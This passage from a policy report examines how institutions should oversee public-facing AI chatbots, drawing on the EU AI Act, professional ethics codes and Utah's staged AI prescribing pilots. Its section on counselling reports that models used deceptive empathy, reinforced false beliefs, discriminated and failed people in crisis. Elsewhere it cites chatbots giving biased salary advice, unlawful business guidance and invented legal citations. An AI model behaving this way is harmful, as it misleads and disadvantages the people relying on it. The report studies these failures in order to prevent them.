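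| The specific risks of harm to them | Women who have taken childcare leave get lower scores |
| How people will oversee the system | Advisers see the reasons for a score and can overrule it |
| What will happen if a harm occurs, including internal responsibilities and complaints | A named manager suspends the scoring and reviews past refusals |

The deployer must update the assessment when any of this changes, and can build on an existing data protection assessment. It then notifies the market surveillance authority, the national body that enforces the Act, using a standard template. A deployer that is a public authority must also enter a summary in an EU database. Article 27 doesn't require the market surveillance authority to approve the assessment before the service opens, and it sets no limit on how large a difference between women and men is acceptable.

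The system provider has more duties, including managing risks, checking its data, documenting the system and achieving an "appropriate" level of accuracy, for which the Act sets no figure. An institution that buys an ordinary chatbot and later uses it to rank people takes on these duties itself, because it has changed the system's purpose.

### How far advice can steer

The argument for light duties is that information services do a lot of good at low risk. Before the Berufsinfomat, users had to search three German-only AMS databases. About 12% of the questions in the chatbot's first month were in other languages. Anyone who doubts an answer can follow the links or see an adviser at one of 73 careers centres, which held 42,605 consultations in 2025. Friends, parents and human advisers can also hold stereotypes about jobs. If describing an apprenticeship required a full high-risk procedure,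 a public service might not offer a chatbot at all.

But advice can affect a career without producing a decision that anyone can appeal, as happened with the widow's pension in the Canadian example. If a chatbot never mentions an electrical course to women, fewer of them may apply, and the low numbers will look like a lack of interest.

Recent experiments suggest that the risk persists in newer models, though not in every kind of advice. *AI Advice Reinforces Traditional Gender Roles* (Born, Curhan and Bowles, 2026) tested four leading models as advisers on job negotiations. The models recommended lower salary targets to women than to otherwise equivalent men. They also emphasized flexibility, caregiving and well-being more for women, and money, mobility and promotion more for men.

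*Gender Bias in Generative AI-assisted Recruitment Processes* (2026) found no significant effect of gender on the jobs that ChatGPT-5 suggested for fictional Italian graduates (p = 0.27). The two results are compatible, because a model can suggest the same job to a woman and a man but suggest that the woman request a lower salary. A test of the Berufsinfomat that compared only job titles would miss this difference in salary advice. Neither result shows how the Berufsinfomat behaves, since it adds AMS pages and its own filters.

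The main uncertainty is how many people follow the advice. The experiments measured what models recommended, not what job seekers did next. If most users treat a suggestion as one idea among several, the harm may be small. The harm is likely to be greater for a 15-year-old who knows little about the labour market than for an experienced electrician checking a pay scale.

Careers advice should have duties between a disclosure notice and the full high-risk regime, because the most useful check is fairly cheap. The AMS already publishes starting salaries for almost 1,800 occupations. It could write 200 user profiles, submit each one several times as a woman and as a man, and compare the average starting pay of the jobs the chatbot recommends. Both versions of a profile would state the same interests, so the chatbot could still suggest work with children to a woman who wanted it. Staff could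 check separately for differences in advice about hours, childcare and negotiation.

The AMS would need to set the largest acceptable pay gap before the test. It could then let its department for women's employment policy keep the service closed until the chatbot passed. That power would have given the department's objections in December 2023 some force.

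## Professional codes compared with institutional prerequisites

If a careers adviser in Vienna keeps steering women away from electrical work, a manager can retrain or dismiss the adviser. Librarians, lawyers, psychologists and civil servants also work under written codes, and a serious breach of some of these can end a career. A language model has no career to lose, so when one answers the public, the institution has to take over the duties that a person in that role would have had. The codes were written for people, so the institution also needs some checks that they lack.

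### What four codes require

The American Library Association (ALA) adopted its *Code of Ethics* in 1939 and last amended it in 2021. The code's first principle, which Wang and colleagues quote, commits librarians to "accurate, unbiased, and courteous responses to all requests". Other principles commit them to protecting the privacy of what people look up and keeping their own skills up to date. The code is a framework for handling ethical conflicts. The ALA has no procedure for punishing a librarian who ignores it, but an employer can write it into staff rules. The code also covers library trustees, who may have to approve the purchase of a chatbot.

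AI guidance from the International Federation of Library Associations and Institutions (IFLA) comes closer to a prerequisite. According to Wang and colleagues, it treats chatbots for reference questions as a plausible use, lists bias as a risk to address before adoption, and includes a self-assessment tool. But libraries assess themselves, and IFLA has no power to stop them from deploying a chatbot.

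Lawyers have more detailed guidance. The American Bar Association (ABA) is a voluntary body whose model rules of conduct nearly every state has adapted. In July 2024 its ethics committee issued Formal Opinion 512, which applies those rules to generative AI. Under the opinion, a lawyer must reasonably understand what a particular tool can and can't do, but need not become an expert. The lawyer must also check the tool's output as closely as the task demands. For example, a lawyer who has compared a tool's summaries of some contracts with the contracts themselves, and found them accurate, might not need to read every contract in a larger batch. A lawyer needs a client's informed consent before entering the client's information into a tool that learns from its users, and a standard paragraph in the engagement letter is not enough.

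The opinion also draws on the rules about supervision. Partners must set clear policies on AI, and supervising lawyers must make reasonable efforts to see that staff follow them. Under Rule 5.3, a lawyer is responsible for an assistant's misconduct if the lawyer ordered or approved it. Partners and supervisors are also responsible if they knew about the misconduct in time to limit the damage but did nothing to remedy it. In 2012 the ABA changed the rule's title from "Nonlawyer Assistants" to "Nonlawyer Assistance", which makes the rule easier to apply to software. A law firm would risk discipline if it left a chatbot running after learning that the chatbot told clients to keep their workers' tips, but New York City faced no comparable penalty for MyCity.

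Opinion 512 says lawyers may not rely on a model alone to advise clients. Taken literally, that would rule out most of what a public-facing service does. Alaska's probate assistant falls outside the rule because the court is not the user's lawyer and the assistant explains procedures without advising on anyone's case. An executor who asks which creditors to pay first may not notice the difference between an explanation of procedure and legal advice.

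The American Psychological Association's code starts with five general principles. *TrustMH-Bench* (2026), a set of tests for models used in mental health support, lists them as beneficence and nonmaleficence (helping people and avoiding harm), fidelity and responsibility, integrity, justice, and respect for people's rights and dignity. The principles are aspirations, but the code also has detailed standards that the association can enforce. Under these standards, psychologists must work within the limits of their training, obtain informed consent, and delegate only tasks that the other person can perform competently.

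Britain's Civil Service Code rests on a 2010 statute and forms part of each civil servant's terms of employment. Its four values are integrity, honesty, objectivity and impartiality. Officials must deal with the public fairly and effectively, keep accurate records, and correct errors as soon as possible. A civil servant who sees a breach can complain to the Civil Service Commission, an independent body that can recommend a remedy, but a member of the public who received a wrong answer can't.

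| | Librarians (ALA) | Lawyers (ABA rules and Opinion 512) | Psychologists | British civil servants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competence | Maintain knowledge and skills | Understand the tool and check its output | Work only within their training and experience | Serve the public effectively and correct errors |
| Equal treatment | Equitable service and unbiased answers | No discrimination in legal practice, in states that adopted the rule | No unfair discrimination | Fair treatment on the merits of each case |
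| Confidentiality | Protect what people ask for and read | Get informed consent before sharing client information with a tool that learns from it | Protect clients' information and explain the limits | No disclosure of official information without authority |
| Supervision | No specific duty | Set policies, train staff and oversee their work | Delegate only what others can do competently | No specific duty |
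| Whom it binds | Nobody formally; it addresses librarians, other library staff and trustees | Lawyers, through their state's version of the rules | Members, and others where a state board applies the code | Civil servants |
| Sanction | None from the ALA | Reprimand, suspension or disbarment by state authorities | Expulsion by the association, or loss of licence from a state board | Discipline by the employer, up to dismissal |

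### Which duties carry over to an institution

| Requirement | For a professional | For an institution with a chatbot | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competence | Training, a licence and continuing education | An accuracy test with a pass mark, repeated after changes | Carries over, but needs a different kind of test |
| Referral | Pass on work beyond one's competence | Decline the question and offer a human service | Carries over |
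| Confidentiality | Keep clients' information private | Limit what the institution and provider store | Carries over, but conflicts with keeping logs |
| Supervision | A senior colleague checks the work | Staff review samples of live answers | Carries over in part |
| Discipline | Reprimand, suspension or loss of licence | Suspend a topic, or discipline the responsible official | No counterpart for the model itself |
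| Refusing an improper order | Refuse, or report it | A named official can block a change to the prompt | No reliable counterpart for the model itself |
| Testing the actual service before opening | Entry exams test the person in general | Staff mark answers to the public's real questions | Missing from the codes |
| Logs | Case notes in some professions | A record of each answer and the versions behind it | Mostly missing from the codes |
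| Group-level audit | None | Compare accuracy and refusals between groups | Missing from the codes |

Institutions need a different test of competence for models because exam results are better evidence of a person's ability than of a model's. Someone who has passed a bar exam can almost certainly read a page about housing vouchers and won't give a different answer when "NYC" appears in lower case. MyCity's auditors found that a chatbot can fail in this way. An institution therefore can't rely on the exam scores a provider reports and has to test the finished service on the subject it will cover.

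Discipline is the largest gap. Suspending a chatbot protects the public, as suspending a lawyer does, but it doesn't deter the model. Its effect is also narrower. A lawyer who loses a licence in one state will have trouble getting one elsewhere, but when New York closed its MyCity chatbot, any other city could have opened one on the same model the next day without knowing what had gone wrong. A shared public register of serious errors, listing the model and cause for each, would partly serve the purpose that disciplinary records serve for lawyers.

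The codes lack group-level audits for a simpler reason. They judge a professional's conduct, and a librarian who answers 20 emails a week can't tell whether people with Arab names wait longer. Even researchers who sent hundreds of emails got mixed results on bias among human librarians. A model can answer thousands of test messages in an afternoon, so the institution using it can detect differences that a profession would struggle to find among its members.

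The requirement to keep logs conflicts directly with the library code. Librarians promise to keep people's questions private, and many libraries delete borrowing records so that nobody can demand them later. A 12-month log like GOV.UK Chat's would hold a year of questions about illnesses, divorces and debts. But without any log, the library can't investigate a complaint. It could keep the full text for 60 days, remove names and contact details, and let patrons download a signed copy of their own exchange. Complaints made after 60 days would then depend on the patron's copy, which seems acceptable for a library. A tax agency has less reason to do this, because a taxpayer may not discover a mistake until a penalty arrives.

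### Language models judged by counsellors' standards

Public chatbots get messages that call for more than accurate information. One of the Alaska court's test questions for its probate assistant was "My husband hits me." Counsellors have professional codes for such situations, and researchers at Brown University and Louisiana State University have examined how well language models meet them.

*How LLM Counselors Violate Ethical Standards in Mental Health Practice* (Iftikhar, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) reports an 18-month study with seven trained peer counsellors and three licensed psychologists. The study used versions of GPT, Claude and Llama instructed to provide cognitive behavioural therapy, a structured treatment that helps people question unhelpful thoughts. The peer counsellors acted as clients in 110 sessions. The researchers also simulated 27 sessions from real conversations with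 human counsellors, and the psychologists checked the transcripts for breaches of professional standards. The team identified 15 kinds of violation in five themes. The last column of the table below gives real or imagined examples from public services.

| Theme | What the models did | How it could appear in a public service |
|---|---|---|
| Lack of contextual understanding | Gave standard advice that ignored the person's circumstances | A benefits chatbot tells someone without a bank account to sign up for direct deposit |
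| Poor collaboration | Dominated the conversation and sometimes reinforced false beliefs | A chatbot agrees with a landlord who is mistaken about the law |
| Deceptive empathy | Used phrases such as "I understand" to create a false sense of connection | Alaska's assistant kept offering condolences |
| Unfair discrimination | Showed gender, cultural or religious bias | A careers chatbot suggests massage to a woman and mechatronics to a man |
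| Poor handling of crises | Failed to refer people to help, or reacted coldly to suicidal thoughts | A housing chatbot explains how to end a lease and ignores a mention of violence |

The study is good evidence that such failures occur, and that prompting a model to follow an accepted method of therapy does not prevent them. It does not measure how often they occur, because it was qualitative and its main result is a list of categories. The models are also old by the standards of December 2026.

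Models also have trouble recognising cases they cannot handle. *Therapy as an NLP Task* (2024), an earlier study by members of the same team, compared models with human peer counsellors and found that the models failed to stop and decline when users disclosed self-harm, substance use or specific mental health disorders. Even a chatbot that isn't meant to give therapy, such as one for housing services, should recognise danger and give the number of a crisis line, as a trained receptionist would.

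Public institutions can turn a professional code into a test for models before deployment. *When Support Crosses the Line* (2026) uses scenarios based on Chinese counselling standards to test seven open-weight models for violations of duties such as consent, competence, fairness and confidentiality. Of the principles it uses, 49 come from a trial code of ethics from 2025. One type of scenario checks whether a model picks the right service for the person and correctly states the authority for its advice. A city could write 20 messages for each duty that matters to its own service and treat any failure on the messages about danger as a reason not to launch.

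Human therapists face governing boards and liability for malpractice. Iftikhar said in a statement quoted in IFLScience's *AI Chatbots Found to Violate Ethical Standards* that there are "no established regulatory frameworks" for model counsellors. That is slightly too strong, because Utah passed a law in 2025 that limits what mental health chatbots may do with personal information and requires them to disclose that they are chatbots. But these rules are much weaker than oversight by a board that can hear complaints about bad treatment.

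### Supervised practice in Utah

New doctors treat patients under supervision before they practise alone, and Utah is trying a similar arrangement with software. In October 2026, Nolla Health began a one-year pilot in which an AI system issues first prescriptions for acne. The company runs the service, so it is not a public-facing service in the sense used so far, but the state decides whether each stage may begin.

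A patient answers questions and scans their face with a phone. The system can choose only from approved creams and gels. It must turn away or refer anyone who is under 18, is pregnant or breastfeeding, or has severe acne. ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026) gives the company's account of the stages, and the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* largely matches it.

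| Stage | Patients | What physicians do |
|---|---|---|
| First, at least four weeks | The first 100 | Two physicians independently approve every prescription before the patient gets it |
| Second, at least eight weeks | Up to 500 | A physician reviews every case afterwards, at least once a week |
| Third | The rest of the pilot | A physician reviews a 10% sample each month, and every case with a side effect or a referral |

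ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes daily reviews in the second stage and a weekly sample in the third, but the state and the company both describe a looser schedule.

To move up a stage, the system must agree with physicians at least 95% of the time and cause no serious adverse events, and the state must approve in writing. These prerequisites are more specific than anything in the federal, Canadian or EU rules, none of which sets a pass mark.

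These numbers are weaker evidence than they seem, though. A system that physicians would disagree with in one case out of ten would still score 95 or more out of 100 about 6% of the time by chance. Agreement may also come too easily if the physicians see the system's choice before making their own. Having them prescribe first and compare afterwards would be more informative. The lack of adverse events in the first stage is weak evidence that the software is safe, because two physicians had the chance to stop each mistake. Only the second stage tests what happens without them, and 500 patients without a serious event would leave an upper bound of 0.6% on the rate of such events, by the formula used for Alaska's test. That rate is tolerable for acne cream but would be far too high for blood thinners.

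In the third stage, monitoring will find patterns better than individual mistakes. Suppose the system writes 1,000 prescriptions a month and ten are wrong. A 10% sample has about a 65% chance of including at least one of the errors (1 − 0.9¹⁰), but on average nine of the ten affected patients will hear nothing unless they report a side effect.

Utah has a partial answer to the problem that nobody can discipline a model. Every prescription goes out under the licence of a named physician, patients keep their right to sue, and the company must carry malpractice insurance or insure itself. Serious adverse events must be reported to regulators within 24 hours and put the system back under full review. This gives an injured patient someone to hold responsible. But the arrangement is hard on the physician in the third stage, whose name will be on hundreds of prescriptions that no physician has read.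 An institution that names an official for each topic its chatbot covers should also let that official switch the topic off.

The dispute over an earlier Utah pilot shows how little say a profession may have. The pilot lets a company called Doctronic use AI to renew existing prescriptions. The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) wrote in April that it had learned of the agreement only after the system went live, and strongly recommended suspending it. The board argued that renewals need clinical judgement because a patient who keeps refilling an old prescription can stay on the wrong treatment for years. The state refused the next day. Officials pointed out in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) that a physician was still approving every renewal, that other medical professionals had reviewed the plan before launch, and that the board's role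 was advisory.

The state had a reasonable case for continuing, since full review made the first stage about as safe as ordinary practice, but a weaker case for leaving the board out at the start. The board now has a working group that comments on proposals, but the AI office and the division that licenses professionals still hold the power to refuse them. Both belong to the Department of Commerce, and the AI office has a mandate to foster innovation as well as protect the public. Eric Bressman, a physician at the University of Pennsylvania, said of the Doctronic pilot that the state had in effect given "something that is not human a medical license". *Utah launches AI pilot allowing acne prescriptions without a doctor* (Sunil, 2026) reports that Bressman and other experts don't necessarily oppose AI prescribing but want standards as rigorous as those for doctors.

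A state can waive only its own rules. Sara Gerke, a law professor at the University of Illinois, asked whether Nolla's system is a medical device under federal law and, if so, whether the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) allowed its use. Utah says its agreements don't interfere with the FDA's authority, which does not answer her question.

Staged supervision would suit a library that answers questions by email, because patrons already expect to wait. A librarian could approve the first 100 replies on each subject before they go out, read the next 400 within a day of sending, and check a sample after that. At the Icelandic rate of €10 per evaluation, reviewing the first 500 would cost about €5,000. A live chatbot can't hold each answer for approval, so it would have to start with the second stage and a small group of volunteers. A chatbot that switches to another model should go back to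 the first stage, whereas a doctor's supervised training remains valid when the hospital buys new equipment.

### Why principles work better in medicine

Nolla's software entered a profession that already had licences, malpractice law and an agreed purpose. In *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI* (2019), Brent Mittelstadt, an ethicist at Oxford, argues that AI development lacks such supports, so principles borrowed from medical ethics will achieve less there. He lists four differences between medicine and AI development.

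The first is a common aim. Doctors work to promote the patient's health and owe the patient a fiduciary duty, a legal obligation to act in that person's interests. A company that develops AI has customers and shareholders whose interests may conflict with those of users, so users can't assume its developers will put them first.

Medicine's long professional history has also given doctors detailed norms of good conduct. Medicine has proven methods for putting principles into practice, whereas an AI developer who wants to be fair has no tested procedure for turning fairness into a design. Doctors who break the rules can lose their licence or be sued, but AI developers have no equivalent professional accountability.

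Without these supports, agreement on principles can mean little. *The State of AI Ethics Report (October 2020)* (2020) summarises Mittelstadt's point that words such as "fair" win wide support partly because they hide political disagreements. Two officials could agree that the voucher service should be fair when one means group fairness and the other means individual fairness.

The argument was aimed mainly at private developers, so it may not apply to a public institution such as a city or a court, which already has legal duties. The four differences need to be considered one at a time.

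Public institutions are more likely than companies to share aims with the people they serve, but they rarely owe a fiduciary duty to the person asking. A tax agency has to collect money from people as well as advise them. Civil servants serve the elected government, whose interests may have differed from the user's on the day America.gov stopped answering some questions about the 2020 election. A library comes closest to medicine, because it has little to gain from giving a patron anything but the best answer.

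Public institutions have a strong claim based on history, because governments were publishing official guidance long before anyone built chatbots, and they have norms for it. Because the Government Digital Service already had standards for every published page, it could mark GOV.UK Chat's answers strictly.

Public institutions are held accountable unevenly. The British ruling on police facial recognition is the kind of enforcement Mittelstadt found missing from AI, and it turned a broad principle into a duty to check for bias. In the United States, a pensioner misled by the federal government usually gets nothing, and New York's technology office could disagree with all seven of the Comptroller's recommendations. By Bovens's definition, the federal government and the technology office each have a forum to answer to, but the consequences are weak.

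The argument applies most strongly to proven methods. An institution can have a clear duty to be accurate without knowing whether it is meeting that duty. Canada's tax agency had promised people accurate information, but its agents still failed to answer most of the auditors' questions on individual taxes correctly. The agency had no reliable way to measure whether it was keeping its promise and faced no consequence for breaking it. Prerequisites are an attempt to supply both. Methods such as staged pilots and fairness audits are promising but new, and nobody has yet shown that services that pass them do less harm in use than services that don't.

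*On the Efficiency of Ethics as a Governing Tool for Artificial Intelligence* (2022) discusses Mittelstadt's argument and raises the question of whom AI standards could be imposed on. For a public-facing service, they can be imposed on the deploying institution, which is easy to identify and already has legal duties. The model's provider is still largely outside those duties. It owes the people who use the service no duty like a doctor's to a patient, and the institution can bind it only by contract.

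### Whether codes adapt faster than law

A defender of professional codes could reply that legislation is too slow for this technology. The European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act in April 2021, for example, but the Act's duties for the uses listed in Annex III won't apply until December 2027. The defender could add that professions can interpret their rules without waiting for a parliament, and that they know the work better than legislators do.

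The legal profession is the best example on the other side. Business Law Today's *ABA Ethics Opinion on Generative AI Offers Useful Framework* lists California, Florida, New Jersey, New York and Pennsylvania among the states whose bar regulators have issued opinions or guidance on generative AI. Existing rules can also cover new tools without any new guidance. Lawyers already had to check what they filed, so in June 2023, less than seven months after ChatGPT launched, a federal judge in New York could fine two lawyers and their firm $5,000 for a brief that cited court decisions the chatbot had invented.

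The claim that professional codes generally adapt faster than government rules is weak. The American Bar Association's (ABA) Opinion 512 appeared 20 months after ChatGPT. By then the White House had issued its 2024 rules for federal agencies, and Utah had passed a law and opened its AI office. The library code has changed even more slowly, with four amendments between 1939 and 2021, each at least 12 years apart. The ABA moved fairly quickly because a committee interpreted existing rules without changing their text. Government bodies can also act without new legislation, as the White House budget office did when it replaced its 2024 memo about a year later.

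Rules that can be issued quickly may also be non-binding or easy to reverse. Opinion 512 does not bind the state courts that discipline lawyers, and IFLA can publish new guidance quickly partly because no library has to follow it. The White House memo bound agencies, but a new administration could remove the duty to notify people about AI as easily as the previous one had added it.

The Utah Legislature (2024) sensibly required every agreement to specify the safeguards and the limits on a system's use, but left the numbers to the agreements themselves. The state could therefore tighten the Doctronic pilot without a new law. The agreement originally let the system advance after physicians had reviewed 250 prescriptions in total. Now each group of medicines needs its own 250 reviews, so a good record on one kind of drug no longer counts towards another. A law on public chatbots could likewise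 require an outside body's approval before any service opens, and leave librarians, lawyers or benefits specialists to revise the test questions and pass marks every year.
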